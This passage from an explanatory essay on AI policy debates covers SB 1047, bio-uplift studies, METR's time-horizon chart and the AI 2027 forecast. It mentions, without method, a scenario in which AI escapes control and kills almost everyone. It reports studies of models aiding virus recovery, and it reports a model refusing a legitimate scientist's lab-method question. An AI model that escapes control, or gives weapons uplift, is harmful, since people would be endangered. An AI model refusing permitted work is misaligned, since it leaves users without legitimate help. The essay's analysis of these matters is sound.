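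The perjury claim became less accurate as it spread. a16z's *SB 1047*, an interview with one of the firm's partners, warned that "misrepresenting a model's capabilities" to the proposed regulator could put a developer in jail. That is nearly right, although a reader could easily take it to include honest mistakes. Y Combinator, a company that funds and trains start-ups, promoted a version in which developers could go to jail without lying, "simply for failing to anticipate misuse". Wiener answered both firms in a public letter in July, writing that good-faith mistakes and wrong predictions are not perjury. Fortune (2024) quotes him complaining of "inaccurate, inflammatory statements".

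A better argument for opponents was that an ambitious prosecutor could threaten a developer with a perjury charge when the developer had only made an honest mistake. Brookings acknowledges that some people feared this, but notes that prosecutors rarely charge perjury and even more rarely win. A developer might still reasonably worry, since an investigation is expensive even if it ends without a charge.

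Brookings is unsure whether "misrepresentation" is the right word for criticism of the kill switch. Fei-Fei Li, a prominent Stanford AI researcher, wrote that the provision would devastate open-source AI because developers cannot shut down a model that other people have downloaded. At the time, one part of the bill supported her claim and another did not. Some of the bill's defenders were too confident. *California's AI Safety Bill Is a Mask-Off Moment for the Industry* (Lovely, 2024), published in *The Nation*, accused a16z of lying about the bill and said that Wiener had amended it to make the exemption for open models clear. The legislature then had to amend the same clause again.

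*Lies and deception*, which Lovely wrote with a co-author, also contains a mistake. It objects to a16z's statement that the bill would impose "civil and in some cases criminal liability" on developers, saying that this liability applied only to people who intentionally lie to the government. That is true of the criminal liability, but the state's attorney general could also bring a civil suit against a developer whose carelessness led to a catastrophe, without showing that anyone had lied. Checking a statement against the bill can show that it is false, but calling it a lie also requires evidence that the speaker knew it was false, which is much harder to get.

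The errors in a16z's reply to Wiener are harder to spot. The letter of 2 August (a16z, 2024) begins by calling his intentions laudable, then argues that the bill would hold back investment. According to Brookings, the firm also misread the definition of a developer and told him that the bill covered fine-tuning "regardless of training costs". Readers may be less likely to check the definition because the letter is polite and makes an economic argument.

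Several of the opponents' objections were sound. The May version of the bill left a developer responsible for a model no matter how much someone else had altered it. "Reasonable assurance" had little legal history, whereas courts have applied "reasonable care" for centuries. The bill would have made open release riskier for a company if a jury thought the model too dangerous to give away, and Brookings notes that people could strip the safeguards from leading open models in 45 minutes for under $2.50. Casado mainly objected that the bill held developers liable. He told a conference that this broke with 30 to 40 years of software policy, though he said it was "maybe" worth doing for AI (Brice (2024), in *A16z’s Martin Casado says he doesn’t want to drive the AI regulation*). These are judgements about what the law should be, so they cannot be settled by reading the bill.

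### Did the false claims cause the veto?

The false claims probably changed the bill. Brookings thinks the misreading of "reasonable assurance" likely played a role in its removal, and legislators dropped the perjury clause after opponents had attacked it for months. But the biggest concession came from a disagreement over policy rather than a misreading of the bill. Anthropic opposed letting the attorney general sue over careless safety practices before any harm was imminent, and asked for that power to be removed.

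Newsom's stated reason for the veto suggests that the false claims did not cause it. Lovely's *With Newsom's Veto, Big Tech Beats Democracy* quotes his objection that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a "false sense of security", because smaller ones might turn out to be just as dangerous. He understood the bill's scope correctly and thought it too narrow, a complaint he could not have made if he had believed that it burdened start-ups and academics.

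Politicians do not always give their real reasons, and the false claims could also influence Newsom indirectly, by building opposition to the bill. In a letter to him, Representatives Zoe Lofgren, Anna Eshoo, Ro Khanna and others wrote that the bill would make companies follow federal guidance that did not yet exist. Sunny Gandhi, a co-sponsor of the bill, replied that the guidance existed and that the bill did not make anyone follow it. Nancy Pelosi then cited both the letter and Li's article when she opposed the bill, and OpenAI cited Pelosi and the representatives. Anyone counting opponents would have found a professor, a group of legislators, a former Speaker of the House and a leading AI company, without seeing how much they relied on one another. Even if Newsom believed none of the four claims, this opposition from his own party made it politically harder for him to sign the bill.

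It is impossible to say how much of that opposition came from the errors. Lofgren's district covers much of Silicon Valley, and technology companies and investors have given her hundreds of thousands of dollars. She also made a serious argument that "the science surrounding AI safety is still in its infancy". That is hard to reconcile with a16z's assurance, less than a year earlier, that science had solved AI's black box problem, yet both claims served as reasons not to regulate.

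### "The Doomer narratives were wrong"

In August 2025, just after OpenAI released GPT-5, two White House advisers said that events had refuted the pessimists. David Sacks, President Trump's AI and crypto czar, wrote on X that "The Doomer narratives were wrong". He described them as predictions that one model would improve itself, leave its rivals far behind and quickly become superintelligent. Instead, he wrote, the leading models were clustering around similar scores and their makers kept overtaking each other. The other adviser, Sriram Krishnan, wrote that events had effectively disproved the idea of imminent artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can.

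Sacks was right that the models were clustering, and in late 2026 the best models from the leading companies were still close together.

His conclusion does not follow from the clustering, though. The clustering counts against a prediction that one company would have pulled away by August 2025, and few people had made that prediction. The scenario *AI 2027* set its crucial events later. Most other worries about AI do not depend on one company pulling ahead. If criminals can use a model to break into hospital computers, the existence of four equally capable rivals does not reduce the danger, and a government would have to make sure that every company's safeguards worked. Sacks did add that the race was moving fast and the picture could change, which makes his post more careful than its best-known sentence.

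Krishnan's claim has held up less well. One disappointing release is weak evidence about the next, and "imminent" gives no date after which a forecast could be judged wrong. Models have improved so much since then that an official who stopped preparing for AGI on his advice would have lost a valuable year. It still isn't clear that he made a technical error, because people disagree about what counts as AGI. The checkable mistake in both posts was declaring forecasts wrong before their dates had passed.

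The administration's policy was less dismissive than its advisers' posts. America's AI Action Plan, which the White House published that July with Sacks as a signatory, admitted that developers often cannot explain why a model gave a particular answer, and called for more research on the problem. In 2026, when AI companies reported serious safety incidents, the government worked on a framework for the cyber risks of advanced AI systems. Techdirt objects that officials are drafting it in secret and that it treats small companies worse than Biden's framework did. Both objections are about how the government is handling the risk, and they presuppose that it considers the risk real.

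Neither man appears to have retracted his post. Sacks was still the AI czar in March 2026, when he endorsed a16z co-founder Marc Andreessen's complaint about Biden's AI policy and added that Biden's AI staff had gone to work for Anthropic. MRC Free Speech America (2026), a conservative group, reports that this post drew nearly 60 million views.

### Whether dismissals cost less than warnings

No one appears to have lost a job or an audience over these dismissals, whereas Hancock's whole declaration was excluded and MIT Sloan took down Siegel's paper on ransomware. The cases differ in more than the direction of the error, so the unequal consequences may not reflect a double standard.

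Comparing people in similar positions removes much of the gap. Murphy and Sacks both held public office and posted something careless on social media, Murphy to warn and Sacks to dismiss, and both kept their positions and influence. Hancock and Casado both gave official bodies false information, but only Hancock faced opposing lawyers and a judge. Nobody at the Senate forum had the job of checking Casado's statement. In Hancock's case, the judge did no more than correct the challengers, who were on the dismissive side, for using West's book selectively. Hancock's offence, citing articles that do not exist, was much more serious, so even this comparison within one courtroom does not reveal a bias.

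The fairest comparison is between Siegel and a16z. Each published a claim about AI that specialists found absurd, and each had a commercial interest in it, since a cybersecurity company funded Siegel's collaboration and a16z invests in AI start-ups. Siegel's paper was taken down soon after the criticism. According to *Lies and deception*, Casado still had the letter to Biden pinned to the top of his Twitter profile months after he admitted the error. In this case the dismissal did have milder consequences. But bias in favour of dismissals may not be the reason, because a university depends on a reputation for accuracy in a way that an investment firm does not, and that could explain the difference.

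The earlier calculation with Bayes' rule suggests another reason why an error might hurt a lobbyist less than a professor. In that example, one error cut belief in a conclusion from 75% to 56% for a reader who had thought the source 70% likely to be careful. Suppose the same reader gives an investor with money at stake only a 20% chance of being careful. The same error lowers that chance to 5%, but belief in the conclusion falls only from 50% to 42%, because the reader was never relying on the investor much. Casado gave his audience a reason to rely on him less when he told the conference, "I'm a venture capitalist, so clearly I've got a bias". He also said that he had been driving the debate over SB 1047 and should not have been.

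Money and access also get a speaker heard by policymakers, whether or not they trust him. *Lies and deception* puts a16z's size at $43 billion and reports that it hired one of Newsom's closest advisers to lobby against SB 1047. The firm has since helped to fund Leading the Future, a political committee that attacked Alex Bores, a New York legislator who supports AI regulation and ran for Congress in 2026. One advertisement hardly mentioned AI and instead attacked his earlier work. A former venture capitalist, in *We Can’t Let My Former V.C. Colleagues Buy Off Our Democracy*, interprets the campaign against Bores as a threat to every other legislator who takes up AI regulation. An official who fears such a campaign will keep taking the firm's calls, however many errors its letters contain. The firm has also kept its allies in business. In July 2026 it signed an open letter on freely available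 models alongside Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta, as The State of AI reports.

But both sides have money. Executives at Anthropic and others backed a rival committee, Public First Action, which spent more than $3 million supporting Bores. Murphy did not need an investment fund to keep his influence after his tweet, because he had a Senate seat. The people on both sides who kept their influence hold positions that do not depend on being right about technical details.

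Testing whether the direction of an error matters in itself would require the missing combinations, such as a wealthy investor who exaggerates a danger or an independent academic who wrongly denies one. Li is the closest example of the second. Newsom listed her first when he announced a new group of AI advisers on the day of the veto. But she was not clearly independent, because a16z had invested in her company, and the bill's wording gave some support to her claim about the kill switch.

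## Checking the citations on AI and biological weapons

A weak claim is harder to notice in a policy paper than in a tweet or an open letter, because the references make it look as if somebody has checked it. The warning that AI models could help people make biological weapons reached policymakers partly through policy papers.

Anyone can test a paper of this kind by picking a claim, opening the source it cites, and seeing whether that source supports the wording. If the source relies on another, the checker opens that one too, and continues until they reach data or run out of sources. The checker then asks whether the original study could have produced the opposite result. A second person can repeat every step, which is not possible with a story about one speaker's downfall. But the method measures only how well a claim is supported. A true claim can have terrible references, and checking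 them does not show what any legislator thought of them.

### Where the references led

*Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023), a paper from the research institute GovAI (the Centre for the Governance of AI), argues that some highly capable models will be too dangerous to release for anyone to download, at least at first, partly because they could help with biological weapons. In November 2023 a pseudonymous writer who feared a ban on open models took the paper as a sample of the field and published a check of every reference on biological weapons.

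Some references were only background. Two described chemistry systems built on GPT-4. Human experts had supplied one of these systems with 17 specialised tools, so it was hard to tell how much of the result was due to the model. A third reference, a statement from a biosecurity meeting, mostly cited government documents.

Other citations were to AI companies. Anthropic had written that experts spent more than 150 hours testing its models, and that a model without safeguards could let a bad actor work faster than with the internet alone. Comparing the model with the internet is right, but Anthropic published neither the data nor the method. Seger and colleagues also cited a newspaper report in which Anthropic's chief executive told Congress much the same thing. Both citations rest on the same unpublished source, so they count as one piece of evidence.

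That left two research papers. Jonas Sandbrink's overview of AI and biological misuse reported no experiment, and Sandbrink called the risks largely speculative and asked for careful tests. *Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* (Soice, Rocha and colleagues, 2023) did report an experiment. Sandbrink and the statement from the biosecurity meeting both cited it, so three of GovAI's references traced back to the same hour of work by a few students. The auditor concluded that, apart from Anthropic's unpublished data, the case rested on this experiment, which had no control group of participants working without a language model.

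### What a missing control group hides

Soice and colleagues had three small groups of students without scientific training investigate whether chatbots could help a non-expert cause a pandemic. Within an hour, the chatbots had given the students a good deal of relevant information. The researchers concluded that once somebody credibly identifies agents capable of causing a pandemic, AI models will make those agents widely accessible, even to people with little laboratory training. The study had no comparison group of students using a search engine for the same exercise.

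Without that comparison nobody can estimate uplift, which is the extra ability a person gains from an AI model compared with using other resources. Suppose 9 of 12 students with a chatbot find what they are looking for. If 3 of 12 similar students succeed with a search engine, the chatbot has tripled the success rate. If 9 succeed, it has made no difference, and if 11 succeed, it has lowered the success rate. The chatbot group scores 75% in all three cases, and recruiting 1,200 students with chatbots would only measure that 75% more precisely.

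In a later laboratory trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), 68.8% of the beginners who had AI models succeeded in growing cells, compared with 55.3% of those with only the internet. Citing the first figure alone would exaggerate how much the models helped.

Citing the same experiment three times made matters worse. A reader who gives the warning a 40% chance of being true and lets each reference raise the odds by half ends up at 69%. Counting the experiment once would give 50%. But if the students would have found much the same information without chatbots, the experiment is hardly evidence of uplift, and the reader should have stayed close to 40%.

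### What the experimenters and other readers replied

SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation that employed some of the experimenters, had also been involved in a follow-up study, which again had no internet-only group. One of the follow-up's authors, replying to the audit in a personal capacity, agreed that such a group would have made the work substantially more rigorous and said the team had discussed including one and decided against it. The author also accepted that the study did not show that the open models available at the time significantly raised the risk from non-experts.

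The author stood by the claim about future models, arguing that a capable model is more than a search engine because it can act as a cheap expert tutor, explaining an experiment and discussing its design. The author added that anyone confident that models won't help a bioterrorist should be willing to bet that they will have almost no effect on drug research within three to ten years. The auditor replied that a tutor in general biology would be nearly as useful to an attacker as a tutor in weapons, so restricting open models would achieve little while company chatbots still answered innocent-looking questions. A control group could not settle this disagreement, because it is about whether the restriction would work.

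Other readers found mistakes in the audit. The auditor had introduced the GovAI paper as an argument for banning powerful open models. The paper actually asked developers to assess the risks and hold a model back if they outweighed the benefits, and it noted in a footnote that it did not claim existing models were already too risky. The auditor conceded paying too little attention to the difference between current and future models, but maintained that the paper mixed the two by describing distant dangers and then asking for action soon.

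The audit itself also contained an unsupported citation. The auditor justified the choice of paper by saying that many AI policy people had praised it as good and thoughtful, but a reader pointed out that these people were all co-authors of the paper. One of the co-authors added that they had only said they were pleased to have contributed and complimented the lead author.

The auditor's harshest charge was that Open Philanthropy, a large grant-maker that had funded much of the work in the chain, might have wanted "science" that could only give one answer. An employee of another organisation it funded could recall only one project that the funder had specifically requested, and a reader pointed out that it had also paid for research that found AI to be an unimportant contributor to the risk. Shared funding is a reason to check the work closely, but it does not prove a motive.

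These replies damaged the auditor's rhetoric more than they damaged the main finding. Even a SecureBio employee, who argued that researchers in the field hold evidence too dangerous to publish, agreed that none of the papers showed that current models increased the risk. Another reader mentioned that RAND, an American research institute, already had a more rigorous study under way.

### Adding the control group

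RAND published its final results in January 2024, and OpenAI released its own study the same month (*Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation*, 2024). The trial by Hong and colleagues and *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) both appeared in February 2026. All four studies compared people who had AI models with people who had only the internet.

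| Trial | Participants | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND | 45, in teams of three | Plan an attack | No significant difference in scores |
| OpenAI | 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students | Answer research questions in writing | With GPT-4, accuracy rose by 0.88 points out of 10 for biologists and 0.25 for students, neither significant |
| Hong and colleagues | 153 beginners | Laboratory work over eight weeks | 5.2% finished the core tasks with AI, 6.6% without |
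| Zhang and colleagues | 57 beginners | Biology problems on a computer | 4.16 times as accurate with AI |

The two early studies tested models that are far behind today's, so they are now mainly of historical interest. People also read too much into them at the time. Walsh (2024), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, objects that RAND announced that AI models "do not increase the risk of a biological weapons attack" when it had tested only planning. A team with long experience of AI models, which RAND added partway through, scored almost twice as high as the corresponding teams. This suggests that skill mattered more than access, though the result comes from only one team.

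OpenAI's study was too small to detect anything but a very large effect. Critics also disputed its statistics. Researchers who make many comparisons usually set a stricter threshold for each, because ten independent comparisons at the standard 5% threshold have a 40% chance of producing at least one significant result by luck. According to Walsh, OpenAI's results would have been significant without this correction. The conclusion about whether GPT-4 helped therefore depended partly on a statistical choice that few legislators would have known about.

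Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2025) reviewed the published research in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* and reached a conclusion close to the auditor's. They criticised the students' experiment for lacking a baseline and found that the evidence did not support popular concerns about AI and biological risk. They added that access to information is only an early step, and that an attacker would still need materials, equipment and skill. Four of the 13 authors worked for Cohere or Mistral, AI companies with a commercial interest in the answer. The review also contains a slip that makes the evidence look more reassuring. A caption states that every study with an internet comparison found a non-significant increase, but the table beneath it lists the significance of Anthropic's result as unclear.

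*Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025), published by RAND at the end of the same year, argued the opposite. It reports dialogues in which three models from 2024 gave accurate guidance on recovering a live virus. It also describes a terrorist who taught himself difficult chemistry, to show that determined amateurs can acquire practical skills. This seriously challenges the argument that inexperience is a barrier. The dialogues show what a model can supply, but the title's claim that models *increase* the risk needs a comparison with what people could do without them.

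The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues came closest to testing that. It gave beginners a fully equipped laboratory and harmless tasks that resemble steps in making a virus. Only 4 of the 77 people with AI and 5 of the 76 without it finished the core sequence. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 40% with AI and 19% without it. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a real doubling of the odds. Pooling all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a hindrance) to 2.62. A legislator could fairly cite the trial as evidence against an enormous effect on beginners in mid-2025, but not as proof of no effect.

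Many people attributed the result to a lack of tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that comes only from doing the work. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, went back to the participants' notebooks and found another cause. In one task, the original analysis counted 56 people with AI as having asked for the right materials, and 12 of them (21%) succeeded. But many of the 56 had also asked for wrong materials and then used them. Only 29 had tried an approach that could have worked, so the success rate at the practical stage could be as high as 41%. This is an upper estimate, because the 29 may have been the more able participants. The models had often given bad advice, and models from 2026 no longer made several of the same mistakes. These findings weaken the reassuring explanation that beginners simply lack practical skill. Three SecureBio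 scientists and their colleagues make a broader case against that explanation in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026).

The effect was much larger for work on a computer. The plausible range for the figure of 4.16 is 2.63 to 6.87, well above no effect. However, the result depends heavily on ten people, who did six of the eight problem sets, alternating between working with AI and without it. Zhang and colleagues also found that the models often did better alone than with a beginner's help. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, likewise concludes that uplift may be much greater for digital analysis than for physical laboratory work.

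AI may help experts too. In Anthropic's 2026 tests of Claude Mythos Preview, biologists with doctoral-level training scored 0.64 out of 1 on planning tasks with the model and 0.37 with the internet alone, a statistically significant difference. None of the plans was fully workable.

The old design problem persists, and it can produce reassurance as easily as alarm. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026), from the AI company Reflection, describes a small trial in which beginners spent five hours on a written plan, some relying solely on Reflection's model Beam and others solely on a rival model, Kimi K3. Reflection concluded that neither offered material uplift. Comparing two models can show which one helps more, but not how much either helps beyond what the internet already provides, unless both groups' plans were so poor that neither model could have helped much.

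### A badly supported claim can be true

Evidence since 2023 supports only part of the students' conclusion. Nobody has shown that the 2023 chatbots gave beginners a significant advantage. The forecast that later models would help non-experts with difficult biology has held up well on computer tasks. The strongest claim, that people with almost no laboratory training would gain wide access to dangerous agents, remains unproven, and the 2025 laboratory trial is evidence against it for the models of that time.

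The auditor was therefore right that the references did not support the warning, but it would also have been a mistake to infer that the danger was imaginary. As in the earlier Bayes' rule example, a reader who discards a worthless source should return to the belief they would have held without it. Showing that the warning was false would have required good evidence of no uplift, which the small early trials could not provide.

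A critic can doubt that AI has produced novel viruses and still want the research to stop. Guerra (2026), in *Newly created viruses are a warning*, calls for layered defences after scientists used AI to produce what they described as novel viruses. eukaryote (2026), in *Did AI synthesize novel viruses?*, disputes a claim of this kind about viruses that infect bacteria. The blogger compares the model to one trained on many copies of a famous poem, which produces a close imitation when given the opening line. But eukaryote still wants the scientists to stop, because a later model might succeed in making novel viruses.

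### What became of the concern

Governments continued to address biological risks from AI. President Biden's executive order of October 2023, issued just before the audit, made biological threats a focus of model testing and set a lower computing threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Peppin and colleagues report that the EU then mentioned biological risks in its AI Act, and that British and American government institutes tested models for them. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but his administration warned again that July, in its AI Action Plan, that AI could help malicious people make pathogens. California's SB 53, signed two months later, requires large developers to publish how they handle catastrophic risks, including expert-level help with biological weapons.

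Not all official advisers accepted the strongest version of the warning. In January 2024 the US National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology concluded that AI models did not yet significantly increase the risk, because they offered nothing beyond what was already on the internet. A year later the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) described growing evidence that AI was lowering some barriers for both beginners and experts. Both judgements could have been reasonable at the time, since the models had improved in between.

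Companies went further than most laws required. Zhang and colleagues write that Anthropic's uplift trials contributed to its decision to place stricter safeguards on Claude Opus 4. OpenAI lists safeguards among its commitments in *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age*. Turner (2026) reports in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* that OpenAI's safety document for GPT-6.2 has 16 pages on biological capabilities. In September 2026, Anthropic disclosed five worrying cases of biological research with Claude. Gounder (2026) stresses in *Anthropic report* that the company blocked them voluntarily and that there are no legal guardrails against such use.

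These precautions have drawbacks, which is one reason the quality of the evidence matters. *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026), written by a biologist, compares several models' responses to a question about a laboratory method used to analyse patients' samples. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds, while every open model in the comparison answered. The safeguards inconvenienced a legitimate scientist, and anyone refused could turn to an open model, which brings the argument back to the issue in the GovAI paper.

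Opponents of restrictions did use the weak evidence. The auditor cited it against limits on open models, and Peppin and colleagues cited it in urging policymakers not to mandate tests that lack scientific rigour. But they asked for better studies and closer attention to specialised biological models, and did not ask governments to ignore the risk. Other organisations do not seem to have shunned SecureBio either. Its scientists worked with Scale AI on the controlled computer trial and with RAND on the reanalysis of the laboratory trial. It probably helped that SecureBio had adopted the missing comparison, though RAND's example and the growing importance of the subject could explain the partnerships just as well.

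The fact that the concern survived is weak evidence that policymakers forgive bad citations. Many officials may not have heard of an online audit of one paper's references. Others may have thought that even a small chance of a pandemic justified testing. Some may also have better evidence than the public does. The *International AI Safety Report* notes that key findings about attackers and safety tests stay confidential to prevent misuse. Officials who have seen those findings have little reason to care about GovAI's citations. Outsiders cannot check whether the confidential evidence comes from studies with a control group.

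## Forecasts and measurements that policymakers read

Governments preparing for AI need to know how fast it is improving. Since March 2025, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, has published a widely shared chart of this progress. The chart was a main input to the forecasts behind *AI 2027*, an April 2025 scenario in which an AI company may lose control of its own systems. Vice President JD Vance said in May 2025 that he had read the scenario. METR and *AI 2027* each made a technical error and later acknowledged it publicly.

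### How METR measures progress

METR rates an AI model by its time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. Its researchers have assembled about 230 tasks, mostly in software, that take a person anywhere from a second to more than 20 hours. They pay skilled people to do the tasks and average the times of those who succeed. Where they have no successful attempt, they estimate the time. Each AI model then tries the tasks several times, and METR fits an S-shaped "logistic" curve to the results:

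P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here t is the length of the task, h is the model's 50% horizon (the task length at which the formula gives a 50% chance of success), and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. An h of 12 hours and a β of 0.6 come close to METR's results for Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from February 2026. With those values, the model should succeed on 82% of one-hour tasks, 50% of 12-hour tasks and 40% of 24-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon is about 70 minutes, so the 12-hour figure would mislead an official who wants to know what work AI can do reliably.

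*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page METR updates with new results, corrects the common belief that the time horizon is how long an AI model can work alone. The horizon describes how hard a task is, and AI usually finishes a task several times faster than a person would.

### A mistake worth about two months

Until 3 March 2026, METR's calculation penalised steep curves. Statisticians use such penalties, called regularisation, to stop a curve from fitting noise in a small dataset. This penalty had no good justification and made every curve slightly too shallow.

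A shallow curve overstates the 50% horizons of the best AI models, because they pass most of the tasks and METR has few tasks long enough to show where they start to fail. Suppose a model succeeds on 80% of one-hour tasks and nobody has tested it on longer ones. The curve puts its 50% horizon at 4 hours if the slope, β, is 1, and at 5.7 hours if β is 0.8.

METR explained in a long technical note that removing the penalty lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. The estimate for Opus 4.6 fell from about 14.5 hours, which Aigazine had reported, to about 12 hours.

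AI's time horizons double so quickly that growth soon makes up for a 20% cut. Reversing the cut requires horizons to grow by a factor of 1.25, which takes about 0.32 of a doubling. If horizons double every seven months, METR's long-run estimate, that takes about 2.3 months. Growth has been faster recently. In a revision of the chart that January, METR (2026) put the doubling time at 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024. At those rates, growth would make up for the mistake in about six weeks or four weeks, respectively.

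METR had never claimed to know the horizons that precisely. It first published a figure of 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The top of that interval is 11 times the bottom, a gap of 3.5 doublings, or two years of progress if the horizon doubles every seven months. A 20% cut would have lowered the estimate to 3 hours 51 minutes, still well inside the interval. In a list of the chart's limits published by METR, one of its main creators admits to having no idea whether the true value is 3.5 hours or 6.5.

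The mistake also made the trend slightly steeper, because it raised the newest models' horizons most. Between GPT-4 in March 2023, at 3.5 minutes, and Opus 4.6 almost three years later, the uncorrected figures imply a doubling every 4.4 months and the corrected figure about every 4.6. METR's planned revision in January had changed the estimates far more. By adding and replacing tasks, it raised GPT-5's horizon by 55% and cut that of one GPT-4 version by 57%. METR wrote that progress since 2023 now looked 20% more rapid, but this was a small error, because a fall in doubling time from 165 to 131 days means growth is 26% faster.

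### Larger doubts about the chart

METR's technical note also tests other reasonable ways of doing the analysis. Several would lower the results by more than the correction did.

| Change to the analysis | Effect on the 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| Fit a different shape of curve | Up to 35% lower for recent models |
| Use only tasks that METR has kept private | 40% lower for Opus 4.6, within 5–10% for most others |
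| Allow for errors in the task lengths | Perhaps 30% lower for the best models, but anything from 0% to 60% is possible |
| Treat every task over 8 hours as an 8-hour task | 10–15% lower for recent models |

The calculation can also lower a model's horizon when the model does better on easy tasks. If Opus 4.6 had passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, instead of failing a few, its horizon would have dropped from 12 hours to 9, because the curve would have been steeper.

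Outside critics mostly object to the tasks and the human testers. Nathan Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, points out that METR recruited its testers largely through its employees' contacts and paid them by the hour, which gave many of them a reason to work slowly. Only the fastest person on each task got a bonus for speed. He also cites a small METR test in which engineers who maintained a piece of software fixed problems in it 5 to 18 times faster than the hired testers did. If that ratio held everywhere, a five-hour task would take an expert 17 to 60 minutes. The difference is 2 to 4 doublings, many times the size of the regularisation mistake. METR answers that its times describe a capable newcomer, such as a freelancer, and not someone who already knows the project. That choice is defensible, but a legislator who reads "tasks that take humans five hours" would not guess that the humans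 are new to the project.

Witkin's criticism about realism is also well supported. METR's tasks have clear goals that a computer can score, and when METR first divided them by how messy they were, no model succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half. He is less convincing on contamination, the risk that AI models saw the answers in training. He estimates that almost two thirds of the tasks in the main group carry some such risk, but he counted families of tasks, which vary in size, and included tasks whose solutions were never published. After enlarging its task set, METR counted 28 of the 157 tasks in that group as having public solutions. The large drop for Opus 4.6 on private tasks looks suspicious, but Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public ones, and METR found no sign in simple checks that the model had memorised the research tasks responsible for most of the difference.

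A reader replied to Witkin that the slope of the chart matters more than the exact hours, because the growth rate stays the same if all the task times are inflated equally. Witkin had already argued that inflation is probably worse for long tasks, where expertise saves more time. Recent work mostly supports the reader. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in the human times and for failed human attempts, and found that the doubling time never moved by more than 10%, although the horizons themselves could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR gave the hardest tasks to its best people, which could change the doubling time.

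Equal steps on the chart may also differ in difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI, so going from 3 to 30 minutes was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. And each part of the line is based on few tasks. According to *How to game the METR plot*, only 14 tasks were between one and four hours long, the range in which the leading models advanced during 2025.

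Secondhand summaries can do more damage than any of this. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of an article in *MIT Technology Review*, gives the original chart's doubling time as four months, but METR's main estimate was seven. Over two years, doubling every seven months multiplies the time horizon by 11, and doubling every four months multiplies it by 64. Four months is closer to the recent trend, so the mistake happens to mislead readers more about what the chart originally showed than about AI progress.

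### Did the correction hurt METR?

Nobody appears to have used the regularisation mistake to discredit METR. METR noted the mistake in one line on its results page, and its *Progress Report* (2026) lists "a modelling error correction" among its work for the winter. Critics continued to attack the chart for other reasons. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam (2026) compares projections based on the chart with OpenAI's and Google's records of how their own staff use AI. He calculates that, at 80% reliability, the projected horizons are 33 times as long as those in OpenAI's data and 41 times as long as those in Google's. He still describes METR's people as competent and honest, and credits them with working on the problem.

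METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added longer and more open-ended tasks. The full title also says that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Newsroom America reported that Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, welcomed the new tasks. In one of the new tests, AI models designed evaluations for METR's staff, who found none of them useful.

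METR's experience fits the view that correcting errors promptly preserves trust, but it is a weak test of that view. The mistake was small, and METR announced it, explained it and published the code. A penalty on the steepness of a curve is also harder to ridicule in one sentence than a figure implying that a city's residents each drink a fifth of a litre a day. Nobody knows what would have happened if a hostile outsider had found the penalty first.

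### The forecasting model behind *AI 2027*

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote *AI 2027* with Eli Lifland and three others. They describe month by month how a fictional company automates its programming and then its research, and reaches superintelligence before the end of 2027. AI kills almost everyone in one of the scenario's two endings.

The forecast used two methods to estimate when AI could replace a leading company's programmers. One started from a benchmark of AI research tasks and added time for the gaps between passing it and doing the job. The other extended METR's trend by taking the current horizon, choosing the horizon an AI would need, and calculating how long the doublings in between would take. In one version every doubling took equally long, and in another each took 10% less time than the one before. The forecast then allowed for AI speeding up the research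 that improves it.

In June 2025 titotal, a pseudonymous writer with a background in computational physics, published a long critique of the equations and code. A central objection was to the accelerating version, in which the starting horizon has little effect on the forecast date. Suppose the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. Even infinitely many doublings then take only 45 months in total (4.5 / 0.1), so the horizon becomes infinite in under four years wherever it starts. Going from one hour to about 1,000 hours takes ten doublings, or 29 months. Starting from 3.6 seconds, about a thousandth of an hour, would take 20 doublings but only 40 months. At a constant rate, the weaker starting point would add 45 months instead of about ten. The forecast therefore depended mostly on the assumption of acceleration, and much less on METR's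 measurements than a reader might have supposed.

titotal also objected that the accelerating curve fitted METR's past data badly when run backwards, and that a graph Kokotajlo's team had shared did not come from their model. Lifland replied at length, accepted some of the criticisms and defended the general approach. The main argument for acceleration is that an AI able to do any task a person can do, however long, would have an infinite horizon, and steady doubling never gets there. The METR researcher who listed the chart's limits thinks this a good argument, but notes that there is little data on how sharply growth will accelerate. Changing that one assumption in the team's later model can move the date of automated programming from 2028 to 2050.

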